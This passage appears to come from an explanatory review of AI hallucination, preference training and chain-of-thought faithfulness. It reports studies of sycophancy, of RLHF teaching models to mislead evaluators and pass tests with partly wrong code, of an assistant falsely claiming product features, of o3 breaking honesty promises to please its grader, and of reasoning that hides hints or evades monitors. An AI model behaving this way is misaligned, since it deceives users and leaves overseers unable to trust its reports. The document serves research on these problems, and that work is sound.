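A low hallucination rate can also result from very limited knowledge. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate on the current list, at 8%. In August 2026, the lowest rate Artificial Analysis had measured was 1%, for another small model, MiniCPM5-1B.

### Are hallucinations inevitable?

In OpenAI's announcement, Kalai and colleagues reject the claim that hallucinations are inevitable, arguing that language models "can abstain when uncertain", which their theorem allows. A program that always abstains is enough to prove that hallucinations are avoidable, but nobody would want to use it. It is harder to determine how many right answers a model must give up to avoid its errors.

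Suppose a model faces 100 questions. Its best answer has a 95% chance of being right on 40 of them, a 60% chance on another 30, and a 10% chance on the last 30. If its confidence is accurate, the penalty for a wrong answer determines which groups it should answer.

| Policy | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything (*L* = 0) | 59 | 41 | 0 |
| Answer above 50% (*L* = 1) | 56 | 14 | 30 |
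| Answer above 75% (*L* = 3) | 38 | 2 | 60 |
| Never answer | 0 | 0 | 100 |

Removing the first 27 errors loses only three right answers, while removing the last two loses 38, because the model's guesses on the hardest questions were rarely right.

Suppose the model has the same knowledge but can't tell the three groups apart. It is right 59% of the time overall, so it assigns 59% confidence to every answer. With a penalty of 1 it answers everything and makes 41 errors, and with a penalty of 3 it answers nothing. It can avoid every error only by giving up all 59 right answers.

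The main objection to OpenAI's position is that abstaining when uncertain helps only if the model is uncertain about the answers it gets wrong. Kalai and colleagues reply that it can be easier for a model to recognize its limits than to answer correctly. A small model with no knowledge of Māori can decline every question in Māori, whereas a model with some knowledge must work out how confident to be in each answer. They also note that accurate confidence takes much less computation than accurate answers. But large models usually have partial knowledge of many subjects, like the second model, and the Māori example doesn't show that they can judge each answer reliably.

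The measurements support a position between the two. Most of the answers GPT-5-mini withheld were wrong, so its uncertainty was informative. But all four larger models answered too often when the stated penalty was high. Guo and Li's theorem also shows that a model with too little memory can't distinguish some falsehoods from facts, so better judgment can't remove every error.

A model can therefore avoid false answers by abstaining, but it loses some right answers too. More knowledge or more accurate confidence can reduce that loss. Neither can make every question answerable, because some require information the model can't obtain.

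### What a model gives up by abstaining

Abstaining always reduces *coverage*, the share of questions a model answers. (This is different from breadth in the theorems on language generation.) The loss of helpfulness is usually smaller. When GPT-5-mini declines a question, the user loses a right answer about one time in eleven and otherwise avoids a wrong one. But a refusal can send a user to look up something the model could have answered correctly, and a model that refuses often may not be worth consulting. United Nations University's *Why AI keeps making up facts* recommends stated confidence thresholds to help companies balance helpfulness against accuracy.

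Whether abstaining reduces plausibility depends on what plausibility means. "I don't know" is a natural sentence, and a reader may find it more credible than a confident guess. Abstaining does reduce realism, however, if the reference answers come from people who know more than the model. Suppose experts abstain on 2% of questions and the model abstains on 40%. The total variation distance between their answers and the model's is then at least 0.38, and a judge who labeled every abstention as generated would be right 69% of the time.

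A model can also give a less specific answer instead of abstaining. Kalai and colleagues (2025) contrast the overconfident answer "September 30" with "Sometime in autumn". If the model is sure of the season but not the date, the vaguer answer is useful and very likely to be right, but a test that accepts only an exact date would mark it wrong.

A model can also answer and state low confidence. Kalai and colleagues note that some users ignore such warnings, and that accurate confidence alone doesn't prevent errors. A model could give a wrong answer every time, attach 0% confidence to each one and be perfectly calibrated. They accept that grading each response as right, wrong or an abstention is too simple, and suggest that tests should also account for phrases such as "I would guess".

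## Training on human preferences

*Preference optimization* trains a model to produce outputs that human or automated raters prefer. Plausibility here means approval by a reader, and faithfulness means either truth about the world or support by supplied information, depending on the study. No one has proved that this training must make a model less faithful. Mathematically, whether faithfulness rises or falls depends on whether the responses raters prefer tend to be the faithful ones.

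### From comparisons to a reward

Raters usually see two responses to the same prompt and choose the better one. A *reward model*, often a language model adapted to output a single number, learns to predict these choices. Under the common Bradley–Terry formula, raters prefer response *y* to response *y′* with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−(*r*(*x*, *y*) − *r*(*x*, *y′*)))),

where *r*(*x*, *y*) is the reward for giving response *y* to prompt *x*. If two responses have equal rewards, each wins half the time. A response with one more unit of reward wins 73% of the time.

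In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The reward model is imperfect, so developers also penalize the language model for moving far from its original version, *p*_ref. Training then aims to maximize

average reward − β × KL(*p* ‖ *p*_ref),

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and β is the strength of the penalty. The best possible model is

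*p*(*y*|*x*) = *p*_ref(*y*|*x*) exp(*r*(*x*, *y*)/β) / *Z*(*x*),

where *Z*(*x*) makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, call this distribution *p\**. Solving the formula for the reward gives *r* = β log(*p\**/*p*_ref) + β log *Z*. Putting this into the objective turns it into β log *Z* − β KL(*p* ‖ *p\**). The first term is the same for every model, and the divergence in the second is zero only when *p* equals *p\**.

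*Direct preference optimization* (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, needs no separate reward model. It expresses the reward in terms of the ratio of a response's new probability to its old one, plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. That constant cancels when raters compare two responses to the same prompt, so developers can fit the language model to the comparisons directly. In the ideal case, both methods lead to the same optimum, but real training only approximates it.

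### Why faithfulness can move either way

Let *f* be 1 for a faithful response and 0 for an unfaithful one, and let *t* = 1/β, so that a larger *t* means a stronger push toward high reward. Taking the logarithm of the optimum and differentiating shows that log *p* changes at the rate *r* − (average *r*). The average of *f* therefore changes at the rate

average(*f* × *r*) − average(*f*) × average(*r*),

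which is the covariance of faithfulness and reward. All the averages are over the responses of the model as it stands at that value of *t*. If faithful responses tend to earn more than unfaithful ones, the covariance is positive and the model becomes more faithful. If they earn less, it becomes less faithful. Replacing *f* with *r* in the same calculation shows that average reward grows at a rate equal to its own variance, which is never negative. Stronger optimization therefore never lowers approval, as the reward model measures it, whatever happens to faithfulness.

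Suppose a model has two possible answers to a question and gives the faithful one with probability 0.6. If the unfaithful answer earns one more unit of reward, training lowers that probability to 0.36 at β = 1 and to 0.17 at β = 0.5. If the faithful answer earns the extra unit instead, the probability rises to 0.80 at β = 1 and to 0.92 at β = 0.5. Only the raters' preference differs between the two cases.

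A model that already gives the faithful answer nearly every time changes much less. At β = 1, an extra unit of reward for the unfaithful answer lowers the probability of the faithful answer only from 0.99 to 0.97.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove an exact version for any fixed amount of optimization. The total change in a behavior equals its covariance with exp(*r*/β) under the original model, divided by *Z*. They point out that the direction of the change can depend on the amount of optimization, because the exponential gives much more weight to rare responses with very high rewards. For example, suppose 50% of a model's answers are faithful and receive a reward of 1, 49% are unfaithful and receive 0, and the remaining 1% are unfaithful and receive 4. Training at β = 1 raises the faithful share to 57%, but training at β = 0.5, which is stronger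 optimization, lowers it to 11%. A developer who tested only the milder optimization would wrongly conclude that the reward favors faithful answers.

As β approaches zero, the model gives only the responses with the highest reward. If the raters' favorite response to some prompt is unfaithful, no model can be faithful on that prompt and also earn their full approval. This conflict lasts only as long as the raters prefer that response, so better-informed raters could remove it without any change to the model's abilities.

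### Probable text and preferred text

A proved tradeoff does follow from the same formula, but it doesn't involve truth. Tan, Valvoda and colleagues (2024), in *A Probability-Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models*, start from the logarithm of the optimum:

log *p*(*y*) = log *p*_ref(*y*) + *r*(*y*)/β − log *Z*.

In a large sample of text from the trained model, the average of the left side is almost certainly close to the negative of the model's entropy, which is a constant. The average log-probability under the original model plus the average reward divided by β must then also be close to a constant, so if one average is higher, the other must be lower. The result also covers models trained by DPO, because any such model has an implied reward.

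The proposition is weaker than it sounds, because in a large sample from one model the two averages each settle near a fixed value, which leaves little room for a tradeoff. To get larger changes in the averages, Tan and colleagues varied how they sampled from a seven-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 trained with RLHF. They used five sampling methods, each at five temperatures (a higher temperature makes the choice of words more random), and resampled the results into many large collections. Average reward and average log-probability had a correlation of −0.93 across the collections, but reward and log-probability had a positive rank correlation of 0.38 across single responses. This reversal is Simpson's paradox, as in the translation ratings.

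The two quantities that trade off are both kinds of plausibility. They are probability under a trained model and readers' approval, as estimated by a reward model. The equation would set probable text against true statements if raters rewarded those, or against compliments if raters rewarded compliments instead. Whether training makes a model more or less truthful depends on what raters reward, so the equation alone can't predict it.

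### What raters prefer

Much of the research on this question concerns *sycophancy*, the tendency to agree with users or flatter them when they are wrong. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found it in five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When a user suggested a wrong answer but added "I'm really not sure", accuracy fell by up to 27%. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of the questions when a user challenged its correct answers.

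To see whether human raters encouraged this, Sharma and colleagues took 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's helpfulness data. GPT-4 labeled how the two responses in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, and a statistical model then predicted the raters' choices from the labels. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors that raters would prefer a response. They were also more likely to prefer truthful responses, other things being equal. No single feature changed the probability that a response was preferred by more than about six percentage points.

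They also tested the reward model behind Claude 2 on 266 misconceptions. For each one, they wrote a short correction, and generated both a correction with an explanation and a persuasive response that agreed with the user. The reward model scored agreement higher than the short correction 95% of the time. It usually scored the explained correction higher than agreement, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored agreement higher 45% of the time. Both corrections are true, so the short one loses partly because it is a poor response. Human raters without internet access also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder.

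Tone affects raters' judgments of accuracy itself. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), Hosking and colleagues generated responses that varied in assertiveness and complexity. Raters preferred the more assertive ones, and their overall preference scores gave too little weight to factual mistakes. Assertive wording also distorted their judgments of which responses contained errors, so asking raters to mark errors separately doesn't fully remove the effect of tone.

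Shapira and colleagues later measured how common such preferences are. They collected factual questions in which the user hints at a wrong answer or challenges a right one. For each prompt, they had a model write 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the error, then scored them all with public reward models. The corrections had the higher average score on most prompts, but the agreeing responses did on roughly 30% to 40%. Because the model was told whether to agree or correct, the exact share might differ for answers it would give without such instructions.

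Shapira and colleagues trace such a gap to the raters. If the Bradley–Terry formula describes the raters correctly and the reward model has unlimited data, the learned reward favors agreement exactly when the average log-odds of raters preferring agreement to correction is positive. This average can be negative even when raters prefer agreement in most comparisons. Suppose raters choose an agreeing response over nine different corrections 60% of the time, but over a tenth, excellent correction only 1% of the time. They prefer agreement in 54% of all comparisons, yet the average log-odds is about −0.09, so the average reward is higher for correction.

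Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Preference Data to Personalization* that counting agreement overstates the problem, because users are often right. They used a model to grade how much each response in three datasets of human comparisons agreed with the user, and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. The table compares the responses raters preferred with those they rejected.

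| Source of comparisons | Preferred response agreed more | Equal | Preferred response agreed less | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic's crowdworkers) | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena (users of a public website) | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment (raters in five countries) | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

The preference for agreement was small and often largest when the user was right. For valid factual claims, the gap was about 14 points in Chatbot Arena and HH-RLHF. But the preference sometimes persisted when the user was wrong. For invalid claims about morals or relationships, the gap was +23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, +3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment.

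Shapira and colleagues conjecture that raters are most biased when they judge answers to their own questions, because they may share the mistake in the question. Chatbot Arena's raters judge answers to their own questions, and its large gap for invalid moral claims fits the conjecture. But the three projects also differ in their raters, topics and instructions, so the comparison is only suggestive. Still, the spread from +23.4 to −2.3 shows that the sign of the covariance can depend on who rates the answers and how.

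### What models do after training

A reward model's errors may not affect a model's behavior, since the model may never produce the responses that the reward model overrates. Sharma and colleagues tested the reward's effect on behavior with *best-of-N sampling*, which draws *N* responses and keeps the one with the highest reward. Selecting with Claude 2's reward model made some forms of sycophancy less common. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, however, the model became more likely to praise work that the user liked and to repeat a user's mistaken attribution of a poem. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so earlier training also contributed.

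The covariance argument predicts such mixed results, and Shapira and colleagues tested the prediction directly. They divided their prompts into those where agreement had the higher average reward and those where correction did. As *N* grew, best-of-N sampling made the model more sycophantic on the first group and less sycophantic on the second. Over all the prompts, a version of the model trained with RLHF was more sycophantic than the version without it.

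Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest change to the reward that would prevent an increase in sycophancy. It subtracts a fixed amount from the reward of every response that agrees with a false belief, just enough to cancel the advantage that agreement has under exp(*r*/β). In the example with two answers, that amount is the one extra unit of reward. Among all models that are no more sycophantic than the original, the resulting model is the closest to the one ordinary RLHF would have produced. The method needs a reliable detector of agreement with false beliefs, and they haven't tested it in training.

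A model can also win approval for wrong answers without flattery. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen and colleagues gave people limited time to judge a model's answers to programming problems and questions about long passages, before and after RLHF. Training made the model more convincing but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people accepted as right rose by about 24 percentage points for the passages and 18 for the programs. The trained model's programs were harder to read, and some passed all the tests the evaluators had designed despite being partly wrong. Wen and colleagues used ordinary training methods and hadn't set out to teach the model to mislead.

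*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studies a case in which the model is given the facts. An assistant in a simulated shop receives a list of product features that the customer can't see. The customer asks for a certain feature, and the cheapest product has it, lacks it, or has no entry for it. The assistant was a version of Llama 3 with eight billion parameters, already trained with RLHF for the customer's immediate satisfaction. The table shows how often it claimed that the product had the feature.

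| What the product table showed | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| No information | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Feature absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

When the feature was absent, the odds of a false claim rose about sixteenfold. Under the formula, a reward advantage of 2.8β for the false claim would produce this increase. Satisfaction also rose, and more than 80% of responses received the top rating.

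Liang and colleagues estimated the model's beliefs from the probabilities it gave to multiple-choice answers, and found that its claims had diverged from those beliefs, so it hadn't simply lost track of the facts. This is unfaithfulness to supplied information, and it was avoidable, because the assistant could have read out the table. The problem was the raters' approval, since a customer who hears good news is pleased at once and discovers the truth only after buying. *RLHS* (2025), by some of the same researchers, had shown that training on ratings produced assistants that served customers better if raters saw a simulated outcome of the conversation before rating it.

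The experiment is an extreme case, with small models and a reward they could hardly earn by reporting bad news honestly. On a broader set of 2,400 scenarios, Liang and colleagues found increases of only 8 to 10 percentage points in empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and *paltering*, which is misleading someone with true statements.

Training a model to sound friendly may make it less accurate even if nobody rewards errors. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) rewrote responses from real conversations to sound warmer while trying to preserve their content. They fine-tuned five models, including GPT-4o, to imitate the rewritten responses. On questions about trivia, medicine, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories, the warm models' error rate was on average 7.4 percentage points higher than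 the original models'. The difference grew to 11 points when users stated a false belief and to 11.9 points when they said they were sad.

As a control, Ibrahim and colleagues fine-tuned three of the models on the same conversations, rewritten in a cold style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points above the originals' to 13 points below. Most of the warm models did as well as before on tests of general knowledge and mathematics, so the training hadn't made them less capable overall.

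This was training by imitation, with no raters or reward, so it doesn't measure the effect of preference optimization, but it suggests how that effect could arise. If raters like warmth, and a model's warm responses are more often wrong, then reward and faithfulness have a negative covariance even though no rater prefers an error. Warmth doesn't require error, since a response can sympathize with someone and still correct a mistake about medicine. The link is a tendency of these models, probably learned from people who soften hard truths.

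### Automated raters

Developers increasingly use language models as judges, and the judges' instructions can introduce their own bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write grading instructions for 20 values, including empathy and social harmony. The instructions for social harmony rewarded responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong", although nobody had asked for that. For each value, the researchers trained one copy of a small Llama model with a judge that favored the value and another with a judge that favored its opposite.

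After 1,000 steps, the first group agreed inappropriately with users in 39.9% of test cases and the second in 36.9%. The first group's rate was higher for all 20 values, and the gap grew during training. But the researchers had chosen values likely to have this effect, and for 20 values chosen at random the differences went in both directions. Placing a one-paragraph description of the user before the question also had a larger effect, raising inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 points across 14 existing models without additional training.

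A model may also learn to work out what its grader rewards and adjust its behavior to match. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, looked for this in saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from a reinforcement learning run that focused on capabilities, without safety training. They fine-tuned two copies of each version, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the automated grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty; the other set reversed these preferences. They then gave each copy a programming task that it could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest.

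| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version's honesty depended almost entirely on what it had learned about the grader. On 14 sets of programming tasks, the tendency to side with the grader also rose during training, though more on some sets than others. This extends the covariance argument but raises a problem, because a model that follows the grader can look as honest as one that has become more honest in training, as long as the grader rewards honesty. Ordinary tests can't tell the two apart, yet only the second should be expected to stay honest when the grader changes.

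Højmark and colleagues didn't study human raters or a released product, so the percentages don't describe the o3 that people used. The late version broke its promise less often than the early version when it believed the grader rewarded keeping it, so it doesn't simply favor dishonesty.

### Rewarding truth and accurate confidence

If the reward determines whether preference training increases or reduces errors, rewarding factual accuracy should reduce them. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*. They had a language model write several biographies of the same person, split each one into separate claims and checked the claims against Wikipedia. They labeled the biography with the larger share of correct claims as preferred, then trained the model on these preferences with DPO. A variant that needed no reference text used the model's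 own confidence in each claim instead of Wikipedia. Compared with Llama-2-chat, a model of the same size that Meta had trained on human preferences, their best models made 58% fewer factual errors in biographies and 40% fewer in answers to medical questions.

A model can raise its share of correct claims by saying less. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) found that reinforcement learning that rewards only accuracy leads models to do this, making their answers less detailed or less relevant. When they added rewards for detail and relevance, the hallucination rate fell by an average of 23 percentage points across six tests of long answers, and the answers became 23% more detailed. Automated ratings of helpfulness didn't fall, so for this model at least, greater accuracy didn't require less detail or approval.

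Training on ordinary human preferences can also help. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) describes a large improvement on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, after RLHF, although the same training made the model's confidence less accurate. The evidence from OpenAI's earlier InstructGPT is often cited but less clear. Ouyang and colleagues (2022) reported that InstructGPT invented information in 21% of responses to tasks with a supplied text, compared with 41% for GPT-3. But a version fine-tuned only on example responses invented information even less often, so training on preferences doesn't explain the drop.

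A reward can also make stated confidence more accurate. Usually, reinforcement learning on questions with checkable answers gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, which encourages guessing just as accuracy-only tests do. Damani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model state a confidence *q* with each answer, and pay it

*c* − (*q* − *c*)²,

where *c* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the answer has probability *p* of being right, the expected reward is

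*p* − *p*(1 − *p*) − (*q* − *p*)² = *p*² − (*q* − *p*)².

The best choice of *q* is therefore *p*, the true probability, and the model then earns *p*² on average. Since *p*² rises with *p*, the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. An answer with a 60% chance of being right earns 0.36 on average if the model states 60% confidence, and 0.27 if it states 90%. A deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence earns nothing.

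A logarithmic penalty also rewards accurate confidence, but the same 60% answer would earn −0.07 on average under it, so the model would score higher by giving an answer certain to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. The squared penalty avoids this because it never exceeds 1.

In Damani and colleagues' experiments, the new reward made the model's confidence much more accurate without lowering the share of right answers, even on kinds of questions that weren't in the training data. The usual reward made confidence less accurate. Their method needs questions whose answers a program can check, and Tian and colleagues' main method needs a reference text that covers the topic. Developers have neither for advice, opinions and most conversation, so they still depend on human or automated raters.

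## Whether written reasoning matches the model's computation

Many language models write a *chain of thought*, step-by-step reasoning that comes before or alongside the answer. Readers use it to judge whether the answer is sound, and developers search it for signs of misbehavior. Both uses assume that the text shows how the model reached its answer. A reward for correct answers doesn't ensure this, because it doesn't depend on how the model reached them. Faithfulness here means that the text matches the model's computation, while plausibility usually means that readers approve of the text. Nobody has proved that the two must conflict in general, but they do conflict if a model's explanations must look human and its computation differs from human reasoning.

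### Faithful reasoning and convincing reasoning

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* and *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* distinguish faithful explanations from convincing ones. *SIFT* (Mohammad, Shammo and colleagues, 2026) defines faithfulness more exactly for written reasoning. A chain of thought is faithful if the computation it describes caused the answer, and unfaithful if the answer came from something the text leaves out or from a different computation.

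Suppose a model multiplies 47 by 86 and writes that 47 × 80 = 3,760, that 47 × 6 = 282, and that the total is 4,042. A language model reads its earlier words when it computes each new one, so it may have used the two written products to get the total, which would make the text part of the computation. But it may instead have reached 4,042 before it wrote anything, and added the working because answers to such questions usually include some. Every line is correct in both cases, and a reader can't tell which one happened.

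A faithful explanation can also be unconvincing. "I chose C because the last four answers were C" might describe exactly how a model chose its answer, but it wouldn't convince a reader that C is correct. Sun warns that unfaithful explanations can give users unjustified confidence and hide a model's failures. In their survey of reasoning models, Wang and colleagues add that well-structured reasoning makes false content more credible and therefore harder to notice.

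Blau and Michaeli's theorem about images doesn't apply directly to written reasoning. The counterpart of the hidden original image would be the model's computation, which consists of billions of numerical operations rather than text, and there is no collection of true explanations to serve as a reference distribution. A developer with access to the model can also record every number in the computation, whereas a blurred photograph has lost information about the original. Working out which numbers mattered is hard, and someone who sees only the text can't measure that at all.

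Any readable explanation has to leave out most of a model's operations, so a definition of faithfulness must specify which omissions matter. Suppose an explanation is faithful if it includes every factor that decided the answer. A program that adds numbers column by column and prints each step as it performs it meets this standard, and its output looks like the steps a schoolchild would write. So no theorem can show that faithful explanations never look human.

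### When human-looking explanations must leave something out

The formula for the lowest possible share of unfaithful summaries also works for explanations. Suppose a model answers 30% of multiple-choice questions using a shortcut, such as picking the longest option, while human explanations mention that shortcut only 5% of the time. Let *B* be the class of explanations that don't mention it. They make up 95% of the human explanations, but they can be faithful only for the 70% of answers where the model didn't use the shortcut. If the model's explanations have the same statistics as the human ones, at least 95% − 70% = 25% of them must omit a shortcut that the model used.

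The table shows the best possible arrangement for 100 answers.

| | Explanation mentions the shortcut | Explanation doesn't mention it |
|---|---|---|
| Model used the shortcut | 5 | 25 |
| Model didn't use it | 0 | 70 |

Every mention is true here, but the explanations omit the shortcut in five of every six cases where the model used it. The result can be worse if the judge also sees each question. Suppose that the model uses the shortcut on a fixed 30% of the questions and that, for every question, 5% of people's explanations mention it. To match people on each question, the model must omit the shortcut in 28.5% of all its explanations and falsely claim to have used it in another 3.5%.

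The conflict arises only if the explanations must look human and the model's computation differs from human reasoning. If the explanations didn't have to look human, the model could mention the shortcut whenever it used it, and the 25% would fall to zero. The total variation distance from human explanations would then be at least 0.25, and a judge who labeled every mention of the shortcut as generated would be right 62.5% of the time. If training instead reduced the model's use of the shortcut to 5% of questions, explanations that matched human statistics could all be faithful about its use of the shortcut.

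A model's explanation of its arithmetic can differ from the computation it performed. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One part of the model estimated the sum while another computed its last digit. When the researchers asked how it had found the answer, the model described the method taught in school, adding the ones and carrying the 1. Its training text would lead it to write that explanation. But nothing prevented a different one, since users don't need a language model to say that it carries digits.

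### Repeated reasoning without fresh evidence

In *The Reasoning Trap*, Shin (2026) proves a limit on systems in which each round of reasoning starts from the previous round's text. The main example is a debate among copies of one language model about whether some evidence supports a claim. Shin measures faithfulness by *mutual information*, the average number of bits that a text provides about the evidence. This measures faithfulness to supplied information rather than to the model's computation, and the theorem doesn't involve plausibility.

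The theorem needs four conditions:

- The same model, with the same parameters, carries out every step.
- The system receives the evidence only once, at the start.
- Each step depends only on the text from the step before.
- The system combines the outputs of its copies symmetrically.

Under these conditions, the text can't gain information about the evidence from one step to the next. This follows from the *data-processing inequality*, a standard result that processing a message can't add information about its source.

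For example, suppose a file reports three independent tests, each equally likely to be positive or negative. A first draft that gives every result contains three bits of information about the file. If the second draft gives only the number of positive tests, it contains about 1.8 bits on average. If that number is two, a model writing a third draft from the second alone can't recover which test was negative, however capable it is. The model could recover this by rereading the file, and Shin proves that adding new text written with access to the evidence never lowers the total information.

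Shin also states that information must be lost whenever a step turns several different drafts into the same output. This claim is too strong. If two drafts differ only in their greeting, a step that removes the greeting makes them identical without losing any information about the evidence.

The result usually doesn't cover an ordinary chain of thought, because the model keeps the question and any documents in context and can use them at every step. Shin lists single-model reasoning among the cases that meet the conditions, but this assumes that each step depends only on the one before. The limit would apply to a system that discards its documents and continues from its own notes. Shin presents the extension beyond debates as a conjecture for others to test.

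The experiments used 300 scientific claims with supporting evidence. Shin split each response into separate statements and scored how well the evidence supported them. One debate system kept 88% of the accuracy achieved without debate, but its support score fell by 43%. A method that consulted the evidence again in every round recovered 98% of the original score. When the debate ended in a majority vote, the score fell to 1.7% of the original, though a vote alone contains almost no statements to check.

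These results fit the theorem but don't test it directly, because the support score isn't mutual information. Suppose a draft makes three supported statements and one unsupported one. If a later step deletes the unsupported statement, the share of supported statements rises from 75% to 100%, but the deletion adds no information about the evidence.

Shin also asked people to rate how faithful the reasoning was to the evidence. The raters' agreement was at most 0.018, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A reader's approval is evidently a poor substitute for a faithfulness test, at least under these rating methods.

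### Experiments with hints

Researchers can't read a model's reasons directly, so they often change something and see whether the answer and explanation also change. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin and colleagues (2023) added misleading features to multiple-choice prompts, such as making option A the correct answer to every worked example or having the user suggest an answer. This lowered the accuracy of GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 by as much as 36% across 13 tasks. The models wrote arguments for the wrong answers, and only one of the 426 such explanations the researchers reviewed mentioned the misleading feature.

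In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham and colleagues (2023) cut a model's written reasoning short, inserted mistakes into it, reworded it or replaced it with meaningless filler, and then had the model answer the same question. If a serious mistake in the reasoning doesn't change the answer, the model probably wasn't relying on the text. Answers depended heavily on the written reasoning for algebra problems but hardly at all for easy science questions. On most tasks, larger models relied on it less, possibly because more capable models can answer more questions without working them out in writing.

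By 2025, developers were training models to reason at length before answering. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025) tested whether such models acknowledge the hints they use. The researchers asked each question with and without a hint that pointed to a particular answer. The hints included a user's opinion, an answer in the question's metadata, and a message that the model had gained unauthorized access to the answer. When the model switched to the hinted answer, the researchers checked whether it said in its reasoning that it had used the hint.

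Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Both acknowledged it less often on harder questions. Claude's reasoning averaged about 2,060 tokens when it left out the hint and about 1,440 when it mentioned it, so lack of space doesn't seem to explain the omissions.

These percentages cover only answers that the hint had changed. If a hint changed one answer in five and the model mentioned it in a quarter of those cases, 15% of all its explanations would omit a hint that had affected the answer. The results don't show a limit on what models can do. The same models mentioned the hints in many cases, and nothing in the experiment required them to omit the hints in the others.

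*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin et al., 2025) used ordinary questions because planted hints are unusual. The researchers asked models, for example, whether one film came out later than another, and separately asked the same question with the films reversed. If a model answers "yes" to both, at least one answer is wrong. A model that was unsure of the dates would vary its answers between attempts, so the researchers looked for pairs in which repeated answers leaned toward "yes" on both questions or "no" on both. The reasoning often argued convincingly for both answers, although the model seemed to favor "yes" or "no" regardless of the facts.

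| Model | Share of question pairs with this pattern |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.17% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 0.49% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking | 0.04% |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet therefore looks very unfaithful in one experiment and almost perfectly faithful in the other, but the experiments measure different things. Reversing a question exposes a bias only if it is strong enough to produce contradictory answers, and a model can answer consistently while its written reasoning omits what influenced it.

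### What an unmentioned hint shows

A hint can change an answer without making the written reasoning false. For example, a student might notice that her neighbor has a different answer, check her own work and find a mistake. Her corrected working is a true account of how she got the new answer, although it leaves out why she checked.

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue that hint experiments confuse unfaithful reasoning with incomplete reasoning, which is unavoidable when a few sentences describe a huge computation. For some of the models they tested, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test counted as faithful by other measures. They also found evidence that an unmentioned hint can affect the answer by changing the written reasoning, which the model then follows. When models could write more, they mentioned hints much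 more often, up to 90% of the time in some settings.

The objection is strong when the reasoning contains a valid argument for the answer, but weaker when the hint is wrong and the model invents support for it, as in many of Turpin and colleagues' examples. In those cases the omitted hint best explains the answer, and a reader who doesn't know about it will be misled. The longer explanations in Chen and colleagues' study also suggest that more space doesn't always fix the omission.

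Another objection is that most hints are too easy to use. A model can copy a suggested answer without any written reasoning, so what it writes doesn't have to show how it got the answer. *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons et al., 2025) distinguishes reasoning that justifies an answer from reasoning the model needs to find one. When tasks were made hard enough to require written steps, models had difficulty hiding what they were doing. This supports trusting a chain of thought more on problems the model couldn't solve without it.

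Better tests of behavior may not distinguish faithful models from unfaithful ones in every case. Mohammad and colleagues consider any detector that changes a model's input or reasoning and records only the responses. If a faithful model and an unfaithful one respond identically to every change in the test, the detector must give both the same score, because it computes the score from those responses.

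Suppose one program adds two numbers using its written steps, while another looks up the sum and then writes the same steps. Rewording the steps changes neither program's answer, so a test that only rewords them can't distinguish the programs. Inserting a mistake into the steps might distinguish them, because the first program's answer would change. But the second program would pass that test too if it copied its answer from the steps whenever someone had altered them.

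The theorem assumes that the responses match under every available test. It doesn't show that real models produce such pairs, or how common they would be. Further tests or inspection of the model's internal activity could distinguish the responses in some pairs. The theorem therefore establishes a limit on what observers can learn from a given set of tests, but it doesn't show that plausible reasoning must be unfaithful.

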